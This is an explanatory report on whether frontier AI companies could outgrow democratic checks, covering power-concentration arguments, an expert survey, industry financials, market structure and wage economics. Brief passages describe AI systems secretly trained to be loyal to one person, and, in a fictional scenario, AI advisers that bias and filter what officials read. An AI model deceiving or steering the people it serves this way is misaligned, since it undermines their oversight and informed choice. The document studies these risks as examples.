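# Could a few AI companies outgrow democratic control?

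## What would it mean for a company to outgrow democratic checks?

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and several of their chief executives expect to build systems within a few years that can do nearly all human cognitive work. Such systems could make their owners very rich. They could also eliminate many other people's jobs, which now give those people an income and some leverage over employers and politicians. Economists, AI researchers and at least one of the chief executives have asked whether democratic governments could still control companies in that position. This concern is about AI that does what its owners want, and a separate literature covers AI that escapes its owners' control.

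### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do, though definitions differ in how much skill they require. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets the threshold at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. AI could be transformative without being general, for instance if it automated most office work but could not run a company. A frontier AI company trains models that are at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

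Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, borrow from the sociologist Max Weber and define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Under this definition, economic power works through owning, paying and refusing to deal. For example, a supermarket chain can ruin a dairy farmer by no longer buying the farm's milk. Political power works through rules that bind everybody, so a council can set the chain's opening hours whether the chain agrees or not. Economic and political power are distinct, but wealth can help its owner gain political power, and much of the argument depends on how easily it does so.

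Democratic checks are the ways a public limits the powerful. Voters remove a mayor who sold the town park to a friend. A parliament bans lead in paint, and every paint maker has to change its recipe. A profitable retailer pays tax that funds a school its owners' children will never attend. A tenant takes a large landlord to court and gets her deposit back. A food inspector closes a restaurant kitchen until the owner gets rid of the rats. A local newspaper reports that a factory has been dumping solvent into the river, and the factory stops before any official acts. Bus drivers strike, and the operator starts negotiating within a week. Residents march against a new road, and the council drops it.

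In her notes *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar of the non-profit Forethought sorts democratic checks into three kinds. Formal checks are law and elections. Checks on "hard power" exist because money, armed force and the ability to earn are spread among many people. Soft checks include access to information and the tendency of truth to convince people better than lies do. She argues that eroding one kind makes the others easier to erode, and everyday examples support this. An inspector can close a kitchen because a court would back her, a newspaper report can hurt a company because readers vote and shop, and a bus strike works only because buses do not run without drivers.

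A company has outgrown democratic checks when they still exist but no longer change what it does. This does not depend on size alone. A huge firm that still loses court cases, pays new taxes and abandons mergers when a regulator objects remains under control, but a smaller one might not if ministers could not govern without its software. A practical test is whether a well-informed majority gets what it wants when the company strongly objects. Companies win some of these disputes today, but one that had outgrown the checks would win nearly all those that mattered to it, year after year.

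Extreme power concentration goes further, because a very small group makes the important decisions and nobody else can overrule it. Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for the AI-driven kind: AI must enable a few actors to acquire the power, they must use it to disempower most people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. A company could escape control in one country for a decade without meeting the third condition.

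### An argument in four steps

The case for worry, in the economic form that matters most here, runs as follows.

1. Profits from AI pool in a few firms.
2. Most people lose the bargaining power that work gives them, because machines do the same work for less.
3. The owners of the firms turn their wealth into political control.
4. Governments respond too late to stop them.

Each step can fail. Rivals might catch up quickly, so that competition passes the gains to customers and no firm keeps unusually high profits. People might keep jobs that machines do badly or that customers want a person to do. Rich firms might spend heavily on politics and still lose to voters or to other rich firms with opposing interests. A government might tax the companies or break them up while it still has the power to do so.

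Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracy ultimately rests on the economy being unable to run without the population as a whole. If people lose that economic leverage, he writes, "the implicit social contract of democracy may stop working". Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* claims that firms in control of a foundational technology can move from dominating a market to setting its rules. How often this happens is an empirical question.

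A chain of four uncertain steps is less likely to hold than it seems when told as a story. If, for illustration, each step had a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the chance of all four holding would be about 24%. But that figure could be too low, since the steps are not all strictly necessary. Firms bought political influence long before they could automate office work, so wealth might become control even if most people kept their jobs. If people did lose their bargaining power, they could no longer fall back on withholding their labour after losing a political fight.

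### Hadshar's three routes

Hadshar's fullest account is *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. She describes three ways AI could lead to very few people making the important decisions.

Power grabs are deliberate seizures of an institution. One example is a military coup by someone who controls enough automated weapons. An insider might have trained the systems to be secretly loyal to one person, or a company with a large lead in hacking might have taken them over. In the past, a coup needed many people to cooperate, and any of them could refuse.

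Economic forces could concentrate power without anyone plotting to seize it, because some actors might become wealthy enough to sway existing institutions or ignore them. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work better and pay more tax. That reason weakens if a few AI companies supply most of the revenue. In the most extreme case, one company or country grows richer than everyone else combined.

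Hadshar calls the remaining route epistemic interference, meaning damage to people's ability to know what is going on and to act together on it. Secrecy inside AI companies and sheer speed would both do some of this damage. People might also come to rely on AI advisers that are biased towards the interests of the firms that built them. She calls this the least studied of the three routes and doubts that it would produce extreme concentration of power on its own.

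The experts she consulted disagree about which route matters most, and she is concerned about combinations of routes. This report is mainly about the economic route. It discusses power grabs and interference with knowledge where they contribute to that route or result from it.

Several versions of all three routes depend on an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI improves AI at an accelerating pace. The first company to automate its own research would get better systems, which would do better research, and so on. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a rough calculation to explain why AI could speed up research in general. They estimate that global human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. AI's growth barely affects the combined total until its contribution rivals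 the human one, when the total starts to grow at close to the AI rate. They conclude that a century's worth of technological progress could follow in under ten years. More research effort does not guarantee equally faster progress, however, and they accept that progress would be less explosive in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

The distribution of power depends on the gap between the leading company and the rest. If rivals start their own loops a few months later and catch up, everyone has better AI but no single company gains control. Hadshar worries that one company might keep its lead if its first jump or its head start is large enough.

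She illustrates the danger with a fictional scenario. In 2029 a US company called Apex AI builds a system that matches human scientists at AI research, and an intelligence explosion begins. Competitors, some of them Chinese, are months behind. The US government, afraid of losing to China, places all American AI development under a secret council of officials and company executives. Apex takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, unemployment is rising, and the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox AI, which would give the combined firm 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict collapse and Chinese supremacy if the merger is blocked, ordinary people's AI advisers also recommend the merger, and the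 president's proposal fails. By 2035 the US economy has tripled. The executives' systems now draft most proposals, evaluate the options and filter what other council members read, so the executives have no need to seize control openly, though they could.

Nobody in the story cancels an election or uses violence. The story depends on two assumptions that a sceptic would question. The first is that the government itself merges the industry, which removes the competition that might have kept Apex in check. The second is that the bias in Apex's systems stays hidden for years from officials, foreign governments and every competitor with a motive to expose it.

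### Inequality, poverty and powerlessness

High inequality, mass poverty and the loss of political influence can each occur without the others, though people often treat them as one outcome when discussing AI and power.

Extreme inequality, mass poverty and political powerlessness can each exist without the other two. On an island whose one large business is a robot-run fishery, there would be only inequality if the owner took nine-tenths of the income, while the other islanders lived twice as well as their parents did and an elected council taxed the fishery and refused it a new harbour. There would be only poverty if the fish vanished, and the owner and the islanders went equally hungry and met each week to vote on the rations. There would be only powerlessness if the fishery thrived and everyone, including its managers, drew the same high income, but those managers, whom nobody had elected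 or could dismiss, decided what the school taught and whether to attack the next island.

Hadshar predicts that a country like the United States would end up closest to the last case, but with more inequality. In a December 2025 interview, Zershaaneh Qureshi objected that people would never give up voting rights their forebears had fought for, and Hadshar agreed that the vote would probably survive. In her scenario, party insiders choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems from large technology companies. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who offers the best state handouts wins. A small group decides foreign policy and investment, and people go along because they are getting richer. The common reply that voters would not tolerate mass poverty therefore does not rule out this scenario, even if it is true.

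Amodei similarly treats the concentration of economic power as a separate problem from job loss and from inequality itself. He thinks the harm comes from a small group effectively controlling government policy, and he does not object to people making a lot of money.

### Who worries, and who doubts

Amodei, who leads one of the companies in question, said in remarks that Fortune (2026) reported in February that he was uneasy about how far power had concentrated, "almost overnight, almost by accident". The admission is awkward for him, though a company can also benefit from looking more responsible than its rivals. His essay compares today's largest fortune with John D. Rockefeller's, which came to about 2% of US gross domestic product (GDP). The modern equivalent is roughly $600 billion, which the richest person had already passed by early 2026. This compares accumulated wealth with a country's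 annual income, so it conveys scale but does not measure political control.

Some economists reach the same worry through a different argument. Mordecai Kurz, an emeritus professor at Stanford, published *Private Power and Democracy's Decline* in 2026. According to New Books Network's introduction to an interview with him about the book, *Are Capitalism and Democracy Fundamentally Incompatible?*, free-market policy and monopolistic technology have enriched many people but also driven inequalities that harm workers. An endorsement on Penguin Random House's page for the book dates this "second Gilded Age" to the last four decades and counts AI among the forces that have intensified it. Kurz's concern is therefore about concentrated profits and wealth in politics, and it applies even without AGI, while the economy still needs its workers.

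Autor (2026), reviewing a book by the economist Maximilian Kasy, shares Kasy's concern with whose values AI will serve. Those who control the data, computing infrastructure, expertise and energy have the advantage in deciding this. Autor also addresses the objection that AI needs no special political treatment, since makers of breakfast cereal also command capital and expertise, and customers discipline them by not buying. Kasy answers by comparing AI to the enclosure movement, which turned common land into private property, an analogy Autor admires.

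Hadshar and her critics disagree mostly about whether power will concentrate by default. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, raises the fear that concentration in the hands of a few organisations or of AI itself could be the "default path", because better AI has needed ever more computing power and few can afford it. Sceptics expect power to stay distributed unless something unusual happens, and Hadshar's own profile sets out their reasons fairly. AI might hit a ceiling in the abilities that matter for power, such as persuasion or AI research. The feedback loop might be weak, so that laggards catch up. Voters, journalists and existing elites stand to lose their position and will resist if they can see what is happening. Distrust of AI would also help, since anyone trying to seize power might fear that their own systems would turn on them.

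A commenter on Hadshar's notes points out that Norway was already an established democracy when it grew rich on oil, and that it stayed one. The commenter concedes that this is only one country, and that oil income never came near the share of Norway's economy that AI might reach.

Much of the disagreement is about how capable AI will become. Hadshar told Qureshi that if AI had stopped improving at its late-2025 level, she would expect only moderate concentration, within the historical range. Someone who doubts that AI will ever replace most human labour can accept nearly all her reasoning without sharing her alarm.

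### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of a broader group. In a Delphi study, panel members answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks within their own expertise, members spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democratic norms.

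"Power centralization" came fourth by average severity, at 3.47 out of 5, but its exact place means very little because the three risks above it (dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks) each scored 3.49. The panel put its chance of causing catastrophic harm at 18% (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%) if companies and governments carried on as they were, and at 11% if they took pragmatic precautions. When Saeri and colleagues asked every member to pick three top concerns from the full list, 23.5% chose power centralization, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%.

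A ranking like this shows that the concern extends well beyond a few authors, but it doesn't establish that the 18% is right. Saeri and colleagues point out that their panel consists of risk specialists without a record of accurate forecasting, that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. The panel also disagreed more about power centralization than about risks such as cybercrime, where past cases give some basis for an estimate.

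The wording of the category limits the result more than any of this. The category's full name is "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", and its definition covers both rising inequality and the concentration of power in the hands of any "entities or groups". A panel member who feared a dictator with an automated army could have given it the same score as one who feared an AI company that no parliament could tax, or one who only disliked the size of technology fortunes.

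## How concentrated is the AI industry, and will it stay that way?

The argument's first step holds only if profits from AI collect in a few firms and stay there. By late 2026, revenue was certainly concentrated in a few firms, and profits were more lopsided still. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI runs on, made enormous profits, while Anthropic, whose models rank among the most capable, still made a small operating loss.

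### The companies in figures

Anthropic published a prospectus in the autumn of 2026, before first selling shares to the public. US rules require auditors to check the yearly accounts in a prospectus, but not the quarterly ones. According to Financial Express' summary, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, yearly revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. For the first nine months of 2026, The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives an unaudited $33.24 billion, about half of it from the third quarter.

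SpaceX, the rocket company that owns Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, listed its shares in June 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, filed confidentially for a listing the same month, as Eadicicco and Duffy reported in *OpenAI files for IPO* (2026). The public cannot read the filing, so estimates of OpenAI's revenue rest on its own statements and on leaks. In March it reported revenue of $2 billion a month, according to Verdict's *OpenAI submits confidential IPO filing, timing and terms undecided*. At the end of September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its recurring revenue near $70 billion a year.

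The other companies publish quarterly results. In the table below, the figures for Alphabet, Google's parent company, come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), those for Microsoft from ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*, those for SpaceX from KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, and those for NVIDIA from a company press release. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the capital spending of the four largest buyers. Capital spending is money spent on lasting assets, here mostly data centres and the chips inside them. Run rates in the table are the latest quarter multiplied by four.

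| Company | Revenue per year | Basis | Capital spending, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $717 billion | 2025 accounts, audited | $78.7 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $510 billion | run rate, unaudited | $51.4 billion |
| Nvidia | $463 billion | run rate, unaudited | outside Fitzgerald's count |
| Microsoft | $369 billion | run rate, unaudited | $45.2 billion |
| Meta | $201 billion | 2025 accounts, audited | $34.9 billion |
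| OpenAI | about $70 billion | press report | not public |
| Anthropic | $68 billion | run rate, unaudited | rents most of its capacity |
| SpaceX (xAI) | $58 billion, of which AI $30 billion | run rate, unaudited | $19.6 billion, of which AI $16.4 billion |

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on capital goods in 2026. That is about 14% of what the federal government took in during fiscal year 2025 (about $5.2 trillion) and more than 2% of US GDP in 2025 (nearly $31 trillion).

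Few firms publish their computing capacity. SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts on 30 September 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue surges 161% to $14.6 billion in Q3*. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put its capacity at about 1.9 gigawatts for 2025. Either amount would power more than a million American homes.

Anthropic went public at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.1 trillion counting only issued shares, or $1.5 trillion counting all promised shares as well. The shares closed just above $97 on the first day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). OpenAI's March funding round valued it at $852 billion, and Bloomberg reported in September that the company was seeking new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

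### Why these figures are not shares of GDP

Anthropic makes up less of the US economy than the roughly 0.2% you get by dividing its $68 billion by US GDP. GDP adds up value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it bought from other firms to produce them. A bakery that sells $100 of bread made from $40 of flour adds $60, because the flour has already been counted. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure out of revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Most of that spending went to other firms. If a customer pays Anthropic, Anthropic pays SpaceX for a data centre, and SpaceX pays Nvidia for chips, much of the same money can appear in all three companies' revenue.

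Nvidia, by contrast, had an operating income of $77.5 billion in a single quarter. A firm's value added is at least its operating income plus its wages, so at that rate Nvidia's is over $310 billion a year, or about 1% of US GDP if all of it counts as American output. Some of it probably doesn't, since Nvidia has foreign subsidiaries. Very few companies have ever been that large by this measure, but Nvidia is still far from outgrowing the rest of the economy.

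Market value is further removed from GDP, because it reflects all the future profits investors expect, while GDP measures one year's production. In October 2026 Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in a day, although its search engine and data centres had not changed, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth*. Estimates of Anthropic's value fell from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week that autumn, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Market value does give a company some power, since it can buy rivals and pay staff in shares, but a $1.5 trillion company does not control 5% of the country's output.

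Revenue and federal receipts are at least both yearly flows, but profit is a fairer comparison, because a company has to pay most of its revenue to suppliers and employees before its owners can spend any. Nvidia's net income for the quarter was $65.3 billion. Four times that is about 5% of what the US government collects in a year.

### Chips, cloud, models and applications

Concentration varies widely across the layers of the AI industry and is probably greatest in chips. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data centre products in one quarter with a gross margin of 74.8%, which means it spent about $25 to make every $100 of goods it sold. No firm with close competitors can charge four times its production cost for long. Nvidia's largest customers have started to design their own chips, and Google now sells systems built on its TPU chips to outsiders. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* reports that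 Nvidia expects its margin to fall only slightly the following quarter, to 71% or 72%.

Big cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of those data centre products, or 56%. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* also shows that sales to everyone else, including smaller AI clouds and industrial firms, grew 195% in a year, compared with 71% for the big cloud companies. So an increasingly varied group of buyers is purchasing from the same seller. Nvidia also depends on its own suppliers and has committed $390 billion to future supply and capacity, with the latest increase going mainly to memory chips.

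Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the established leaders in cloud computing, the business of renting out computers. Microsoft's Azure took in $33.2 billion in the quarter, and Google Cloud took in $30.7 billion, more than double its figure a year earlier. But a company with enough money can still enter the market. SpaceX's AI revenue grew more than ninefold in a year, to $7.6 billion, and most of it came from renting computing capacity to other developers, including Anthropic and Google.

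The best available market shares for AI models are old. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) gives Anthropic 32% of business usage, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. The same percentages appeared in a July 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, so they should be treated with some caution. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results. The top three alone give 1,024 + 625 + 400 = 2,049, and US competition authorities treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. In 2023, OpenAI's 50% share alone contributed 2,500. The market was therefore concentrated in both years, but less so in 2025, when Anthropic had replaced OpenAI as the leader.

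Applications, the products people use at work or at home, are much less concentrated, because thousands of firms can build on a model they rent. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over a year, up from about 950 a year earlier, although its five largest still supplied a quarter of its revenue. Application firms may also have to compete with their suppliers. OpenAI has released a web browser and a coding agent, and SpaceX bought Cursor, a popular tool for programmers.

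### Who controls the firms

Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, whatever fraction of the company they own. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. People who buy shares on the stock exchange cannot outvote the founders or the trust. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports the company's explanation that reducing the risks of AI requires control and capital to be in fewer hands. Companies rarely tell investors this. A trust might restrain reckless managers, but the public elects neither the trustees nor the founders.

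Founders also keep a majority of the votes at Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Alphabet (Larry Page and Sergey Brin), through shares that carry ten votes each. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the board of the business. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have ordinary shares with one vote each, so their managers depend more on boards and outside investors. Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, had run the company for 33 years when he resigned on 12 November 2026 despite record sales, and the board said it did not intend to reinstate him.

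The companies also own parts of one another. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to put in up to $20 billion more, and Google has committed up to $40 billion. Each held a stake worth over $100 billion at the listing price. Anthropic, in turn, has promised Google about $114.5 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, according to Daily Sabah, while Amazon is due $110 billion or more and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Microsoft has put $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019 and took part in a $26 billion sale of Anthropic shares alongside Nvidia, Google's parent and three other chip companies.

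These stakes can distort a company's reported profits. Alphabet made $200.9 billion in profit in the first nine months of 2026, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). Its operations earned about $40.6 billion before tax in the third quarter, and at that rate they would fall far short of the nine-month total. Paper gains on shares in other companies probably supplied most of the difference. In the third quarter, however, Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings, a loss that CNBC linked to SpaceX and Anthropic.

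Counting firms somewhat overstates the competition, because some firms own stakes in their rivals. Google sells its own Gemini models against Anthropic's Claude, but when Claude wins a customer, Google gains as a shareholder in Anthropic and often as its cloud provider. Google therefore has less reason to compete for that customer than a rival with no ties to Anthropic would. However, a minority stake does not give its holder control, and competition authorities can order a company to sell one.

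### Why concentration might last

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra found fierce competition among the leading model developers, but also economies of scale and scope that could make the market more concentrated later. They worry mainly that one firm might come to dominate the market and that companies might shut out rivals through vertical integration, meaning ownership of several successive layers of the industry.

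Training an AI model is a fixed cost. A company pays it before selling anything, and it is the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. If F is the fixed cost, c is the cost of running one more task and q is the number of tasks, the average cost per task is F/q + c, which falls towards c as q grows. If one firm can always serve the whole market more cheaply than two, the market is a natural monopoly. Water supply is an example, because laying a second set of pipes under the same street would be wasteful.

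Anthropic's accounts give this some support. Its spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to almost $9 billion in the first half of 2026, while revenue rose from $1.16 billion to $16.29 billion. That spending therefore fell from about two dollars per dollar of revenue to 55 cents. The trend ended in the third quarter. Revenue was 47% higher than in the second quarter, but a $974 million operating profit turned into a $567 million loss, which means total costs grew by about two-thirds.

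The "fixed" cost keeps rising because each developer spends more to have a better model than the others. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton showed why markets of this type stay concentrated even as they grow. A bigger market makes it worth spending more on quality, which raises the cost of entry along with the reward. His theory predicts a handful of large firms rather than a single one, which fits the AI industry fairly well so far. Even with its advertising income, Meta planned to raise up to $95 billion from investors in autumn 2026. A newcomer has to find comparable sums without that income.

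The leading AI companies might extend their lead by learning from their users. Developers can study users' corrections and abandoned conversations to find where a model fails, and a better model attracts more users. This loop helped Google in web search for two decades. This is weaker evidence that AI will become a monopoly, because ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users and Google's Gemini app has a billion users, so another user is unlikely to reveal a problem that either company hasn't already seen. Business customers also mostly pay Anthropic by consumption, so one that prefers another model can move its spending without waiting for a contract to end.

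Vertical integration seems the more serious of Korinek and Vipra's two concerns. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains frontier models and owns the search engine and phone software through which many people will encounter them. It can favour its own models at every stage, or charge rivals more for computing than it charges itself. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases and $152 billion of leases and similar obligations, together more than two years of its revenue. Smaller developers cannot rent the capacity that Google has reserved.

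### Two firms and a price war

The consequences for everyone else depend on prices, as a simple example shows. Suppose two firms offer equally good models. Each spends $18 billion a year on training, however much it sells, plus $1 to run each task. Users would buy 20 billion tasks a year at $1 each, and a billion fewer for each dollar added to the price. The users' gain in the table is the most they would have paid minus what they did pay.

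| Situation | Price per task | Tasks sold per year | Users' gain | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms in an all-out price war | $1 | 20 billion | $200 billion | −$36 billion |
| Two firms that just cover their costs | $3 | 18 billion | $162 billion | 0 |
| One firm that just covers its costs | $1.95 | 19 billion | $182 billion | 0 |
| One firm that charges what it likes | $11 | 10 billion | $50 billion | $82 billion |

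If the firms compete only on price, each has a reason to undercut the other as long as a task brings in more than $1, because the training money is already spent. Users then get nearly all the value, and the firms recover none of their training budget. Investors will not fund that forever. Either the two firms settle at a price nearer $3, perhaps because their models differ enough to keep some customers loyal, or one gives up and the survivor can charge $11.

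The market in the example is a natural monopoly, since a single firm can break even at $1.95 and two firms need $3. But the single firm is free to charge more than $1.95. With two firms, society pays for training twice and wastes $18 billion a year, yet users are $112 billion better off than under the monopolist. That AI is a natural monopoly is therefore a poor argument for letting one company supply it, unless somebody regulates the price.

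A rival can hold down the leader's price without matching its model. Suppose a slightly older model is free for anyone to run, cloud firms charge $1 a task to run it, and users will pay $2 more per task for the newest model. The leader can then charge at most $3. At that price it takes in $36 billion a year above its running costs, or $12 billion in four months. If the free models catch up after four months, the leader will not have recovered the $18 billion it spent on training, and it will need to have a better model ready to sell.

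### Rivals that keep catching up

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the capabilities of AI systems, estimates that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four months. Its data to June 2026 also show that the lead changes hands often, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. In *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib reject altogether the comparison of AI with pipes and power grids.

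Seven weeks is short compared with the decades that Google has led in search. But the lead can pass among the same three or four companies indefinitely, so this does not show that power is spreading. Epoch AI's comparison also covers only models that outsiders can test, and a company may have a much better one that it has not released. An open-weight model frees users from its maker's prices only as long as some company is willing to spend billions on training and then give the result away.

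Prices give stronger evidence of competition. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of using a model that matched GPT-3.5, the system behind the first ChatGPT, on a standard knowledge test. The price fell from $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

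Some of that decline reflects cheaper computing, which would lower a monopolist's costs too. But a monopolist passes on much less of the saving to customers. In the example above, if the running cost fell from $1 to 10 cents, competing firms would have to cut their prices by up to 90 cents, while the monopolist would maximize its profit by cutting its price from $11 to $10.55. A price fall of more than 99% would be very hard to explain if a single firm had been setting prices.

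The price of the newest models has not fallen in the same way, because customers keep moving up to them. Anthropic's revenue could therefore grow more than tenfold in a year while older capabilities became almost free. Anthropic's rise is evidence against permanent dominance. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, its revenue was only $41 million two years later, and it then overtook OpenAI in business usage, at least according to Menlo's figures. But it needed more than $140 billion in outside funding, much of it from companies that were already dominant.

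AI is also hurting older businesses. Google has put AI answers into its search engine to keep users from leaving for chatbots, which has made search less profitable. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together generated $62.4 billion in free cash flow, the cash left after investment, over the year to September 2026, down 70% from a year earlier. Their spending might win them the next monopoly, or each might be spending defensively because the others are, in a race that will mainly benefit customers and Nvidia.

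### Would automated research lock in a leader?

The arguments against lasting concentration all assume that followers can keep up. They might not if an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build increasingly capable successors, began at one company first.

Anthropic's prospectus describes a present risk that the company's growing use of AI in research may improve its models faster than its safety work can keep up. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude runs the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which weakens the evidence, but rating errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise in six months.

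A 26% share implies only a modest acceleration. If Claude did its 26% instantly and for free, and people did the remaining 74% at their old pace, the whole job would take 74% of the time, making research about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). By the same formula, research would be 10 times as fast at 90% and 100 times as fast at 99%, so nearly all the acceleration comes as the last human tasks disappear. Anthropic's figures on programming fit this pattern. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company adopted in May 2026, but people were still leading most of the research three months later. The formula might understate the gain if cheap AI labour lets a company run research that it would never have paid people to do, or overstate it because "leading" work under supervision still takes up a supervisor's time.

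Even full automation of AI research would produce a runaway lead only if discoveries did not get harder too quickly. If AI does all the research, each doubling of its capability might also double its research speed. Suppose the latest doubling took 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the next two take 9 months and just under 7. If each needs three times as much, they take 18 and 27 months. Progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last. Nobody knows whether AI research meets that condition, and large experiments, which need scarce chips, could slow it down however capable the AI researchers are.

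If the loop accelerates, a constant lag in time becomes a widening gap in capability. When capability doubles every year, a rival four months behind has a model about four-fifths as capable as the leader's. If capability doubled every month, the same rival's model would be one-sixteenth as capable. The seven-week turnover and the four-month lag come from a period of slower progress, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if progress sped up.

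Followers would still have advantages, because they can hire the leader's staff, study its publications and train their own models on its models' answers, all of which cost less than original discovery. A leader could prevent the last of these by keeping its best model to itself. It would lose sales, but perhaps not be ruined immediately. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026 and then raised another $107.3 billion with its listing. It had $69.8 billion of purchase and lease commitments due within 12 months.

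Dependence on rented computing is a harder limit. Anthropic's commitments for computing and other purchases total about $895 billion, and its main suppliers include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which all develop their own models. A supplier that saw a customer gaining a permanent lead would have strong reason to refuse it more capacity or demand a large share of the gains. Google would be less exposed to this problem because it owns its data centres, designs its own chips and already has a frontier model. If automated research does lock in a leader, a company built like Google is better placed to be that leader than a laboratory that rents computing from its competitors.

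## What happens to wages and wealth if machines can do most work?

Concentrated profits would matter less if most people still earned good wages and employers still needed them. The second step of the argument is that AI would change both. Economists usually study this by dividing national income into the labour share, which goes to people for their work, and the capital share, which goes to owners of assets such as machines, buildings and software. The capital share in rich countries has historically ranged between 20% and 40%, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

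### Why more machines have usually raised wages

As capital accumulates, each unit of it earns less and each hour of work earns more. For example, a bakery with four bakers and one oven gains a great deal from a second oven, but a tenth would sit unused because nobody would be free to load it. Each baker makes more bread when ovens are plentiful, so rival bakeries bid up bakers' pay.

Economists often describe this with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function:

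Y = [a·K^r + (1 − a)·L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much capital contributes to production. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily machines replace workers. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, σ is 2. Machines and workers are gross substitutes when σ is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1. The exponent r is a convenient way of rewriting σ.

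If competition makes firms pay each worker and each machine what the last one added to output, income divides like this:

capital income ÷ labour income = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^r

Suppose capital starts with one third of all income, so the ratio of capital income to labor income is 0.5, and capital per worker then rises tenfold while technology stays the same. If σ is 0.5, r is −1 and the ratio falls to 0.05, which gives capital about 5% of income. If σ is 2, r is 0.5 and the ratio rises to 0.5 × √10, or 1.58, which gives capital about 61%. If σ is 1, the shares stay the same however much capital grows.

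| Elasticity (σ) | Capital's share afterwards | Output per worker | Wage | Total income of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.4 times the start | 2.0 times | 0.2 times |
| 1 | 33% | 2.2 times | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 2 | 61% | 3.0 times | 1.7 times | 5.4 times |

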